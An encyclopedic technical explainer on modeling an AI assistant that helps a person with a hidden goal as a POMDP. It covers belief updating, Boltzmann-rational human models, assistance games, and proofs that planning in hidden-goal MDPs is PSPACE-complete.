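# Assistance as a POMDP with a fixed model of human behavior

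## Helping a person whose goal is hidden

Assistance with a hidden goal is a problem in artificial intelligence in which a machine (the assistant) helps a person (the human) whose goal it does not know. The human knows the goal, and the assistant has to infer it from the human's behavior while helping. Researchers have used the problem to model software that offers shortcuts to folders, aids that guide people with dementia through washing their hands, and programs that build houses alongside a player in the video game Minecraft. Every solution depends on assumptions about how the human will act. A designer can compute the human's and the assistant's behavior together, or use a fixed model of the human and plan only the assistant's actions.

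*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) uses a grid of 49 cells in which a human starts at the center and wants to fetch one object, such as wood, food or gold. Each cell has four doors. The human can walk only through an open door, and a door closes after one time step. The human incurs a penalty of 1 for opening a door, while the assistant incurs none. If the assistant opens the wrong door, the only harm is that the human has to open the right one. The assistant sees the grid and every move the human makes, but not which object the human wants.

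### Values and beliefs

Without the assistant, and with food as the goal, the human faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of choice over time. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the human got there. Often an MDP also has a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which shrinks later rewards. In the door grid, a state is the human's cell and which door is open, if any, which makes 49 × 5 = 245 states. The reward is −1 whenever the human opens a door.

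A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. The value of a state under a policy is the expected total reward from following the policy from that state. If the food lies three cells due east and nothing blocks the way, the human opens three doors under the best policy, so the starting state has a value of −3. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the starting state, opening the east door has a Q-value of −3, and opening the north door has a Q-value of −4 because the human opens a useless door and still needs the other three.

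The assistant has a harder problem because it cannot see the whole state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the decision-maker receives observations that depend on the state but don't fully reveal it. In the door grid, the hidden part of the state is the object the human wants, and the human's moves are evidence about it. The right choice of door can depend on what happened earlier as well as on the current view of the grid, so a POMDP policy has to take the whole history into account.

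That history keeps growing, but a classic result keeps the problem within bounds: an optimal policy can ignore everything in the history except the belief, which is the probability distribution over the hidden part of the state given all observations so far. Here the belief is three numbers, one each for wood, food and gold. When the human takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule updates it:

b_new(θ) ∝ b_old(θ) × π_H(a | s, θ)

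Here θ is a goal, and π_H(a | s, θ) is the probability that a human with that goal takes action a in state s. The ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The assistant gives more weight to goals that made the observed action likely. It can help before one goal stands out. If food lies to the northeast and gold to the southeast, the east door is on a shortest route to both, so the assistant can open it even when the two goals are equally likely.

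### A human who makes mistakes

The update needs the probabilities π_H(a | s, θ), and therefore a model of the human. A model in which people never err is fragile: after one slip by the human, the true goal would have probability zero, and no later evidence could restore it. The usual choice is a Boltzmann-rational human, who takes better actions more often but not always:

π_H(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ_a′ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

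The sum runs over all actions available to the human, and β is a rationality parameter, which Fern and colleagues write as K. They compute the Q-values for a human working without an assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) do the same in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, where they call this person a "solipsistic" expert, meaning someone who doesn't consider how their actions will affect the assistant.

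In this example, the human wants either food three cells east or wood three cells north, and can open only the east door or the north door. If the human wants food, the Q-values are −3 for the east door and −4 for the north door, so the probability of opening the east door is exp(−3β) / (exp(−3β) + exp(−4β)), which simplifies to 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). If the human wants wood, the Q-values are swapped. The assistant starts out 80% sure that the human wants wood, then sees the human open the east door.

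| β | Probability of the east door if the goal is food | Belief in food afterwards, starting from 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

When β is near 0, the human acts almost at random, and the assistant learns almost nothing by watching. When β is large, the human almost always takes the best action (choosing evenly among ties), and a single move can overturn a strong prior. The assumed β affects how the assistant helps as well as what it believes. After the human walks through the east door, an assistant that assumes β = 1 still acts as if the goal is wood, while one that assumes β = 5 opens the next door toward the food. The value of β is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

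### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the human into a second player. Their model, which most later authors call an assistance game, has these parts:

- a set S of world states, which both players see;
- a set of actions A_H for the human and another, A_A, for the assistant;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A), which depend on both actions;
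- a set Θ of possible goals and a reward R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), which both players receive in full;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and the goal, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ.

Play begins with a random draw of a state and a goal from P₀. Only the human sees the goal. At each step both players act, observe each other's action and collect the same reward. (Fern and colleagues have the players alternate, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the human move first within each step.) A human policy π_H and an assistant policy π_A together have a joint expected return:

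J(π_H, π_A) = E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ) ]

The expectation E averages over starting states, goals, chance events and any randomness in the two policies. An assistant policy therefore has a single score across all goals, with each goal weighted by its probability.

One way to solve the game is to search over both policies for the pair with the highest J, called the joint optimum. The alternative is to hold π_H fixed and search over π_A alone. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines a best response to a human policy as an assistant policy that maximizes J when the human policy is fixed.

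A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) point out in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that every joint optimum is a Nash equilibrium. Both players receive the same reward, so a change that helped either of them would raise J, which is already at its maximum. However, some Nash equilibria are not joint optima, as the example of a lamp in the door grid shows.

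Suppose the human can switch the lamp on or off without penalty before the first step. There are still two equally likely goals, food three doors east and wood three doors north, and the human makes no mistakes. If both players understand "on" as food and "off" as wood, the assistant opens the right door every time and J = 0. The reverse code works just as well, so the game has two joint optima. If the human never touches the lamp and the assistant ignores it, the assistant guesses the first door, sees which way the human goes, and gets every later door right. Half the time the human has to open one door, so J = −0.5. This is also an equilibrium, because the human gains nothing by signaling to an assistant that ignores the lamp, and the assistant gains nothing by reading a lamp that carries no information. If the human uses one code and the assistant assumes the other, the assistant opens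 the wrong door every time and J = −3, the same as with no help.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell described this trade-off in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. An arbitrary code can convey almost any amount of information about preferences, but if the person and the assistant use different codes, nothing limits how badly the assistant performs. An assistant that assumes only that people do roughly what they want learns less but is much more robust. The host asked whether to focus on equilibria or to fix a fairly simple human policy, and how to think about equilibrium analysis. Hadfield-Menell said to think about it carefully, and that it is mainly valuable for identifying the limits on what a human can communicate.

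Finding a jointly optimal pair of policies also takes a lot of computation. Even in a one-round game, a human policy picks one of M_H actions for each of N goals, and an assistant policy picks one of M_A replies to each human action, which gives M_H^N × M_A^(M_H) pairs. With ten goals and ten actions on each side, there are 10²⁰ pairs. For games repeated over many rounds, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best joint reward in the long run, unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal. The paper treats coordination as a separate difficulty, because a human and an assistant who learn independently still have to arrive at policies that match.

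### Where the two approaches came from

The first models of assistance treated the human's behavior as fixed. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005), Geoff Fernie, Alex Mihailidis and their co-authors modeled help with handwashing as an MDP and as a POMDP, and professional caregivers judged the resulting policies useful. Two years later, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues generalized the idea in a conference paper with the same title as their 2014 article. They called their model an "assistant POMDP", with the person's unobserved goal as its hidden state. In the 2014 article, they renamed it a hidden-goal MDP and included the human's policy in its definition, along with the states and rewards. They wrote that this policy "need not be optimal in any sense".

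Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected to treating the human as part of the environment. Such a model leaves out a person's incentive to teach, that is, to choose actions because they inform the assistant. Like Fern's, their own method ends in a POMDP, but its single decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who dictates a policy to both the human and the assistant. They conceded that programming both actors in this way is "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggested that the optimal pair of policies might still help in training people to be better teachers.

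Researchers returned to fixed human models when they tried larger problems. Laidlaw and colleagues wanted an assistant for a Minecraft building game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so they fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant as a best response to it. This task is equivalent to a single-agent POMDP, a result they credit to Shah and colleagues in 2020, and they call it an assistance POMDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac later combined the approaches. They start from a Boltzmann-rational human who acts as if alone, then compute the assistant's reply, the human's reply to that assistant, and the assistant's reply to that new human behavior. They prove that this one round of replies reaches a joint optimum for a restricted class of games.

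### The cost of not assuming coordination

The definitions put bounds on what each approach can gain or lose. Write h for the policy the human really follows, BR(h) for the assistant's best response to it, and π_H^opt and π_A^opt for the two halves of a joint optimum. Then

J(h, π_A^opt) ≤ J(h, BR(h)) ≤ J(π_H^opt, π_A^opt)

In the lamp example, let h be the human who always leaves the lamp off. An assistant that assumes the human uses the first code takes "off" to mean wood and is wrong half the time, losing three doors each time, so the left-hand term is −1.5. The best response to h earns −0.5, and the joint optimum earns 0. Not assuming coordination therefore loses half a door relative to the joint optimum, while assuming it when the human does not cooperate loses one door relative to the best response to h.

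These figures come from a toy problem. In practice, an assistant does not know h, so it computes a best response to a model of h. That response can earn at most the middle term, and may earn much less if the model is wrong. The case for planning against a fixed human model therefore depends on how much reward is lost through lack of coordination in tasks that people care about, and how much is lost through errors in the model.

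## How a human model becomes part of the environment

Once a designer has fixed the probability of each human action, the assistant can plan for the human's actions as it would for the weather, which also changes the world with certain probabilities.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses a kitchen as an example. The human wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), and the assistant doesn't know which. At each step, each of them prepares one unit of an ingredient or nothing. They get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise. In the simplest version, the assistant faces a POMDP because the human chooses an ingredient based only on the desired recipe and what is already prepared, without considering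 what the assistant has done or will do.

### The construction

Any assistance game with a fixed human policy π_H turns into a POMDP in the same way:

- **State.** The state is a pair (s, θ) of a world state and a goal. The assistant sees s but never θ.
- **Actions.** Only the assistant's actions a_A remain as choices.
- **Transitions.** After the assistant chooses a_A, the environment draws a human action from π_H and then a new world state from T. The goal stays the same. The probability of human action a_H and new world state s′ is π_H(a_H | s, θ) × T(s′ | s, a_H, a_A).
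- **Observations.** The assistant sees a_H and s′.
- **Reward.** The reward for a_A is the shared reward averaged over what the human might do: Σ π_H(a_H | s, θ) R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where the sum runs over the human's actions.
- **Starting belief and discount factor.** P₀ and γ carry over unchanged.

In a textbook POMDP, an observation depends only on the new state and the decision-maker's last action. A designer who wants to use standard software can meet this requirement by storing the human's last action in the state.

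In the game, the probability of a sequence of events is P₀(s, θ) for the start, multiplied at each step by π_H for the human's action, π_A for the assistant's action and T for the new state. The POMDP has the same product, with π_H treated as part of the environment. Each assistant policy therefore has the same expected reward J(π_H, π_A) in both, and an optimal policy for the POMDP is a best response to π_H. The assistant does not see the rewards during the task, because they could reveal the goal.

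A solution is a plan that branches on what the human does. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, the plan is to prepare meat now, then prepare bread if the human has just prepared bread, tomatoes if the human has prepared tomatoes, and do nothing if the human has also prepared meat.

### The hidden-goal MDP

The hidden-goal MDP of Fern and colleagues is a version of this construction in which the human and the assistant take turns. Formally, it is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩:

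- S is the set of world states, and G is a finite set of goals (Θ in the notation of the assistance game);
- A is the set of human actions, and A′ is the set of assistant actions, which usually includes doing nothing;
- T(s, g, a, s′) is the probability that action a, by either party, leads from s to s′ when the goal is g;
- R(s, g, a) is the reward for an action by either party;
- π(a | s, g) is the human's policy;
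- I_S and I_G are the probability distributions of the starting state and the goal.

One step of the assistant's problem consists of its own action and the human's reply. If the assistant takes action a′ in state s, the probability that the world is in state s″ when its next turn comes is

Σ_s′ T(s, g, a′, s′) Σ_a π(a | s′, g) T(s′, g, a, s″)

If the assistant knew the goal, this would be an ordinary MDP. Fern and colleagues describe a hidden-goal MDP as a collection of MDPs, one for each goal, that share the same world states. Each episode takes place in one of these MDPs, but the assistant starts without knowing which. The door grid has 245 world states and three goals, so the POMDP has 735 states.

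The transition function T depends on the goal mainly so that the model can include communication. A person's request changes the state, and what they request depends on their goal.

In a hidden-goal MDP, the starting state gives no information about the goal, because the environment draws the two separately. The assistance game is more general, since P₀ is a joint distribution over both. This matters when people have been acting in an environment before a robot arrives. In the 2020 dissertation *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Rohin Shah argues that the environment's state is then already evidence of what those people want. On the podcast TalkRL, Shah gave the example of a vase, which is easy to knock over and hard to repair. If it is still intact in a room that people use, they probably want it that way.

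### Updating the belief

Let O_t be everything the assistant has observed up to time t. When the human takes action a in state s, the assistant multiplies its belief in each goal g by π(a | s, g) and rescales, as before. Its own actions leave the belief unchanged, because they carry no news about the goal. (If T depends on the goal, the way the world responds to those actions is evidence too, and the update needs another factor.)

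Sometimes the assistant sees only the result of an action. A sensor may report that a person is now in the hallway without showing how they got there. Fern and colleagues then sum over all the actions that could have led from s to s′:

P(g | O_t) ∝ P(g | O_t−1) × Σ_a π(a | s, g) T(s, a, s′)

For example, a human might have one of two equally likely goals, A and B. At each step, the human moves left with probability 0.8 if the goal is A and 0.3 if it is B, and otherwise moves right. After one left move, the weights are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for A and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for B, so the belief in A is 0.40/0.55 = 8/11, or about 0.73.

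Now suppose the floor is slippery, so one step in ten takes the human the opposite way from what they intended, and the assistant sees only where the human ends up. The human ends up on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 under A and 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34 under B. The assistant's belief in A rises only to 0.74/1.08, or about 0.69.

On a dry floor, a human who moves left and then right returns to their starting position, but the assistant's belief has changed. The two moves together have probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under B, so the belief in A is now 16/37, or about 0.43. An assistant that looked only at the human's position could not tell this situation from the start of the episode, so the assistant's policy has to depend on the history.

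The history matters because the goal never changes, so the first move is as good evidence as the latest. Each left move multiplies the odds of A against B by 8/3, and each right move multiplies them by 2/7, regardless of order. If the human instead drew a new goal at random before every move, old moves would give no evidence about the current goal, and the assistant could forget them.

### When to help and when to keep watching

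Suppose the assistant can help with A or B, and either choice ends the episode. Correct help earns a reward of 1 and wrong help earns −1. After one left move, the expected reward for helping with A is 8/11 − 3/11 = 5/11.

The assistant could also watch one more move before it helps. If the human moves left again, A becomes more likely still, and the assistant helps with A. If the human moves right, the belief in A falls to 16/37, and the assistant helps with B. When the goal is A, this plan leads to the right help with probability 0.8, so it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When the goal is B, it is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The assistant doesn't know which goal is the true one, so it weights the two values by its belief:

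(8/11 × 0.6) + (3/11 × 0.4) = 6/11

The second look adds 1/11, so waiting pays only if the delay costs less than 1/11, or about 0.09. (Many POMDP algorithms work with pairs like (0.6, 0.4), which list what a plan is worth in each hidden state and are known as α-vectors.)

Looking again helps only if it could change what the assistant does. If the first move had been to the right, the belief in A would be 2/9, and B would still be ahead even after a left move. One more look would not help, so the assistant should help with B immediately.

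The calculation changes if the assistant has time to watch two more moves. After one left and one right move, the two goals are almost equally likely, so watching a third move is very valuable. The option to watch a third move also makes watching the second more valuable. After the first left move, waiting is now worthwhile as long as the penalty for each extra move is less than about 0.16. The right choice at one step therefore depends on what the assistant could learn at later steps, which is one reason exact solutions take so much computation.

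### What a fixed human can do

"Fixed" refers to the human's rule for choosing actions. The actions can still change a great deal from step to step, because the rule can depend on anything in the state.

The human can react to help that changes the state. In the door grid, the open door is part of the state, so a human whose goal lies behind it can walk through. If an offer of help doesn't change the world, the designer can add the offer to the state. Fern and colleagues do this in their helper action MDP, a restricted model in which the human accepts help whenever it is useful. The state from which the human acts always includes the assistant's latest action.

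The assistant can also influence how much the human's next action reveals. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes BIGPoint, a program that helps a user move a cursor along a line to one of several targets. The modeled user follows the same rule throughout, pushing the cursor toward the target but getting the direction wrong with probability ε. The program chooses how far each push moves the cursor. If the cursor were to the left of every target, the user would usually push right whatever the target was, and the push would reveal nothing. BIGPoint therefore moves the cursor to the position where the next push will, in expectation, most reduce its uncertainty about the target.

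The human policy in a hidden-goal MDP depends only on the current state and the goal, so it leaves out anything else the person remembers. Fern and colleagues made this assumption for simplicity and note that the framework can also handle richer models, such as models of people who break a goal into subgoals. The designer can put whatever the human remembers into the state. Gori and colleagues explain that if people's behavior depends on the last two situations, the state can hold both. The state can also include a hidden variable that summarizes the person's memory. In their example of a vocabulary tutor, the hidden state is the student's probability of recalling each word. The tutor sees only whether the student recalls a word, uses a model of forgetting to update its estimates, and chooses the next word to practice. These additions make the state space larger and the problem harder to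 solve.

Human models that use history can be worth the extra effort. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained models to imitate people building houses in Minecraft, those that used the history of play predicted people's actions better than those that used only the current state. They attribute this partly to people remembering what they have done, and partly to what the history can reveal about a player, such as their skill.

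The hidden state can also include traits like skill, and these traits can change over time. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models a robot that can ask its human supervisor for assistance. The hidden part of the state is whether the supervisor's trust is low or high, and the supervisor's actions are evidence about it. The next level of trust depends on the current level, the complexity of the task, whether the supervisor's experience was good or bad, and whether the robot asked for assistance. With such a model, a robot can consider how its choices now will affect the way the supervisor treats it later.

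A fixed rule can describe even a person who is still learning what they want. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan et al., 2019), a human repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns from the results, while a robot sees the choices but not the payoffs. The designer can include what the human has learned so far in the hidden state. The human's choices can then change as they learn, even though they always follow the same rule, such as "choose the option with the best average payoff so far".

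### What a fixed human cannot do

The human's rule cannot depend on the assistant's policy, including what the assistant would do in situations that have not come up. In the example with two goals, the human moves first. Suppose a human who wants A moves left 80% of the time with an assistant that ignores first moves, but 100% of the time with one that acts on them. Nothing has happened yet that could explain the difference, so the human is choosing moves for their effect on the assistant's belief. A fixed model with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 rules this out.

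A fixed model can still describe a person who teaches. For example, a designer could assume that people always move left for A and right for B, whatever the assistant does. But the model can't describe people who start doing this because they expect a particular assistant to understand it.

Malik and colleagues explain why the construction fails without a fixed human model. A POMDP's transition probabilities must be set before planning begins. If the human plans around changes in the assistant's belief, those probabilities depend on the assistant's plan, which the solver has not yet found. Gori and colleagues describe a similar problem for assistants that learn by trial and error. When users change their policy, the assistant has to learn "an ever-moving target", and the usual guarantees that learning will converge on the best policy no longer apply.

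Other methods let the human's policy vary with the assistant's. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, for example, score each assistant policy by the reward it earns with a human who makes the best response to it.

### Comparison with the joint reduction

In the joint reduction of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an imaginary coordinator directs both the human and the assistant. The hidden state is again a world state paired with a goal, but the actions differ because the coordinator doesn't know the goal and has to give the human an instruction for every possible one. In the kitchen, one action of the coordinator might be to tell the human to prepare bread if they want a sandwich and tomatoes if they want soup, and to tell the assistant to prepare bread.

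There are |A_H|^|Θ| ways to assign a human action to every goal, and the coordinator pairs each assignment with each of the assistant's actions. In the kitchen, the human and the assistant each have four actions (choosing one of three ingredients or doing nothing).

| Recipes | Actions with a fixed human | Actions in the joint reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 4 | 4,194,304 |

This is a serious obstacle because exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions. Malik and colleagues avoid it by using the fact that the human knows the goal and sees the whole state. For any plan of the assistant, an algorithm can therefore work out the human's best reply under each goal separately, without trying every combination of replies. They prove that this method still finds an optimal policy and cuts the time and memory for one step of the calculation by a factor of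 about |A_H|^|Θ|. Only the assistant's actions are left to choose from, as in the fixed-human version.

Malik and colleagues' method doesn't require a perfectly rational human. The human can be Boltzmann-rational, for instance, as long as the Q-values take the assistant's plan into account. In a fixed model, the designer calculates the Q-values once, often for a person working alone. Malik and colleagues recalculate them for every plan the algorithm considers. They therefore assume that the human can predict how the assistant will respond to each action, which is a lot to expect of a new user.

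The number of actions is therefore no longer a decisive reason to fix the human model. A better reason is that people may not know the assistant's plan or may not adapt to it.

### Why not learn the goal first?

In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues stated the reduction to a POMDP for any fixed human policy. Shah said on TalkRL that the model was not new, and credited Fern and colleagues and the work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's aim was to explain what makes the model attractive.

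The paper compares assistance with reward learning, which splits the work between two modules. The first interacts with the human and estimates the reward function. The second acts to maximize expected reward under this estimate, which can be a probability distribution. Shah and colleagues show that reward learning is equivalent to a special case of assistance with two phases, one for communication and one for action. An assistant that doesn't have to separate the phases can do three more things.

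A robot that solves the assistance POMDP can make plans that depend on what it will learn later. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. The robot can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask her which filling she wants and then add it. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts would have to wait for her to return before starting the pie, or guess the filling.

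Second, the assistant can limit its questions to those that matter for its plans. A household robot whose only job is to learn Alice's reward function might reasonably ask when she likes to have dinner, but it might also ask where she would hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since that answer is part of her reward function too. An assistant that also considers what is likely to happen can put off that question until an invasion looks likely.

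Third, it can learn from what people do during a task and help with that same task. Shah described a robot that starts by putting dirty dishes in the dishwasher, which is useful in any case. It then sees Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake one day and help the next time, but it couldn't watch and help on the same occasion.

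Shah and colleagues considered a system that alternates between the two modules, with, say, ten steps of learning and then ten steps of acting. According to Shah, this doesn't solve the problem; the modules still don't communicate. The acting module can't plan for what the learning module will learn, and the learning module can't determine which information the plan will need.

In the example with two goals, suppose the assistant can watch up to two moves before helping, and each move it watches reduces its reward by 0.05. If it always watches one move, its expected reward is 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. If it always watches two, its expected reward is 0.55 − 0.10, which is also 0.45. The best policy is to watch one move, help with B if that move is to the right, and watch a second move if it is to the left. This is as accurate as always watching two moves but takes only 1.55 moves on average, so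 the expected reward is about 0.47.

This assistant watches a second move only when doing so raises the expected reward, because the reward has no separate term for gathering information. Similarly, the robot asks about the filling because the answer will lead to a better pie. Its behavior therefore also depends on the human model, since it will plan to ask Alice only if the model predicts that she will answer and that her answer will depend on the pie she wants.

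Shah said these arguments are about optimal assistants and don't address how to build one. An exact solution must track a probability for every reward function the person might have, and Shah described the resulting POMDPs as computationally intractable.

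## How hard the reduced problem is

Fixing the human's behavior leaves the assistant as the only decision-maker. It sees everything except the goal, which never changes. In the worst case, planning is still not much easier than in a general POMDP.

### P, NP and PSPACE

Computer scientists sort yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking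 a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying them all. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is in PSPACE. A problem is complete for NP or PSPACE if it belongs to the class and an algorithm can quickly translate every other problem in the class into it. A fast method for one complete problem would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but the question was still open in December 2026.

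### The decision problem

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, framed assistance as a yes-or-no question. Given a hidden-goal MDP, a number of steps m and a target r, is there an assistant policy whose expected total reward within m steps is at least r? The policy may depend on the whole history, and m can be at most proportional to the length of the problem's description. They proved that this question is PSPACE-complete, even if the effects of every action are fully predictable. If the assistant knew the goal, the question would be in P.

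The question is in PSPACE because an algorithm can search the tree of possible histories while keeping only one branch in memory at a time. The limit on m matters because no algorithm can answer the question in every case for POMDPs with discounted rewards and no final step, as Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*. Planning for both players can also be harder. Emmons and colleagues point out that if the human and the assistant each see things the other does not, finding the best pair of policies is at least as hard as any problem in NEXP, the counterpart of NP in which checking a solution may take exponential time.

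Surprisingly, under the theorem, predictable dynamics don't make the problem easier. Michael Littman showed in 1996 that the same kind of question is only NP-complete for POMDPs in which both the transitions and the observations are deterministic. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) explains that the starting state is the only source of uncertainty in such a model. Once the decision-maker has chosen a deterministic policy, each starting state leads to one sequence of events. With three possible starting states, a plan has at most three branches, so it is short enough to write down and check.

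A hidden-goal MDP with deterministic dynamics lacks this property because the human can still choose at random, so one goal can lead to many histories, as happens with random dynamics in an ordinary POMDP. If the human flips a coin 20 times, each goal can lead to more than a million different histories, and the assistant may need a different response to each.

### The proof on a small formula

The proof translates a problem about logic into a problem of assistance. A quantified Boolean formula makes a statement about variables that can be true (1) or false (0), such as

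∀x₁ ∃x₂: (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂)

In words, for every value of x₁ there is a value of x₂ such that at least one of the two variables is true and at least one is false. The symbol ∀ marks a universal variable, and ∃ marks an existential one. The two expressions in parentheses are clauses. This formula is true because x₂ can always take the opposite value to x₁. Deciding whether such formulas are true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Longer formulas alternate between the two types of variable, so the right value for each existential variable can depend on the values of all the universal variables before it.

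Fern and Tadepalli turn each clause into a possible goal. The human picks one clause at random and keeps it secret. The human and the assistant then set the variables in order. The human flips a fair coin for each universal variable, and the assistant chooses the value of each existential one. At the end, the reward is 1 if the human's clause is true and 0 otherwise. The world state consists of the index of the next variable and a bit v, visible to the assistant, which is 1 if the variables set so far make the hidden clause true.

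In the small formula, the assistant can set x₂ to the opposite of x₁:

| x₁, set by the human | Hidden clause | v after x₁ | x₂, set by the assistant | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁ ∨ x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | x₁ ∨ x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The expected reward is 1. An assistant that ignored the coin and always set x₂ to 1 would fail in the second row, so its expected reward would be 0.75.

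Adding a third clause, (x₁ ∨ ¬x₂), makes the formula false. If x₁ is 1, the assistant can still make all three clauses true by setting x₂ to 0. If x₁ is 0, the first clause is true only if x₂ is 1, and the third only if x₂ is 0, so one of the three possible goals fails whatever the assistant does. The best expected reward is ½ × 1 + ½ × ⅔ = 5/6.

The same reasoning applies to formulas of any length. If the formula is true, some way of choosing the existential variables makes every clause true for every sequence of coin flips, and an assistant that follows it always earns 1. If the formula is false, every assistant policy leaves some clause false after some sequence of flips. That combination of clause and flips has a positive probability, so the expected reward is below 1. A fast method for deciding whether an assistant can reach an expected reward of 1 could therefore be used to decide quickly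 whether quantified formulas are true.

The assistant learns nothing about the goal from the coin flips, because the human flips the same fair coin whichever clause they have picked. A Boltzmann-rational human with β = 0 behaves this way. But the bit v can reveal the goal. In the second row of the table, x₁ is 1 and v is 0, so the hidden clause can't be x₁ ∨ x₂, and the assistant knows the goal before it acts.

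Yet an assistant that always acts as if v were 0 earns exactly as much reward as one that uses v. When v is 1, the clause is true and will stay true, so the assistant's remaining choices don't affect the reward. When v is 0, the assistant can rule out only the clauses that are already true, which its remaining choices don't need to satisfy.

Bovy and colleagues outline the older proof for general POMDPs, in which nature picks the hidden clause and sets the universal variables at random. In Fern and Tadepalli's proof, the human does both. The problem remains hard without averaging over goals. Suppose a designer has no prior over goals and wants to maximize expected reward on the worst-case goal. With a fixed human, this is what Bovy and colleagues call a multi-environment MDP, a set of MDPs that share the same states and actions. The corresponding question is again PSPACE-complete.

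### Helper action MDPs

Fern and Tadepalli attribute the hardness to the lack of constraints on the human, and they identify three difficulties that a more restricted model could remove. A human who acts badly without assistance may reveal little about the goal. The human may ignore useful help. Help may also leave the human worse off than no help.

Their helper action MDP is a hidden-goal MDP with these restrictions:

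- For each human action a_i, the assistant has one matching helper action h_i.
- The assistant acts in a world state s. Its choice of h_i leads to the state (s, h_i), which records the offer and changes nothing else.
- For each world state s and goal g, there is a set Π(s, g) of actions that the human considers acceptable. If a_i is in this set, the human accepts the offer by taking a_i. Otherwise the human draws an action from a fixed probability distribution over the acceptable ones.
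- The next world state depends on the human's action, and not on the offer.
- The reward is 1 each time the human accepts an offer, and 0 otherwise.

The acceptable actions are meant to be about as good as any for a human working alone, so the model assumes a competent person. It leaves out every other reward, since the human already considers the task when choosing actions. In the door grid, a helper action opens a door, and the reward of 1 is the penalty the human avoids. Fern and Tadepalli also had in mind auto-complete and programs that suggest folders, where a person loses nothing by ignoring a bad suggestion.

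Even so, the problem remains PSPACE-complete if the environment is random. In the new proof, the environment sets the universal variables by coin flips, and the assistant suggests values for the existential ones. The human accepts every suggestion before the last, and accepts the last only if the hidden clause is true. With q existential variables, the assistant can expect q acceptances if and only if the formula is true. The restrictions don't prevent this, because a human who finds every action acceptable reveals as little as one who flips coins.

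### When the problem becomes easier

The problem is much easier when the human finds only one action acceptable in each state for each goal. The human then takes that action whatever the assistant offers, so an offer affects only the reward for that step, not where the human goes next or what the assistant learns. Fern and colleagues prove that in this case the assistant maximizes its expected reward by always making the offer most likely to be accepted, even in a random environment. It never has to plan ahead to gather information.

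When two actions are acceptable, the assistant can also use an offer to learn the human's goal. In the door grid, suppose again that the food lies to the northeast and the gold to the southeast. Opening the east door is certain to help but reveals nothing about the goal. If the assistant opens the north door instead, a human who wants food walks through it, and one who wants gold opens another door. The assistant learns the goal but risks losing a reward now.

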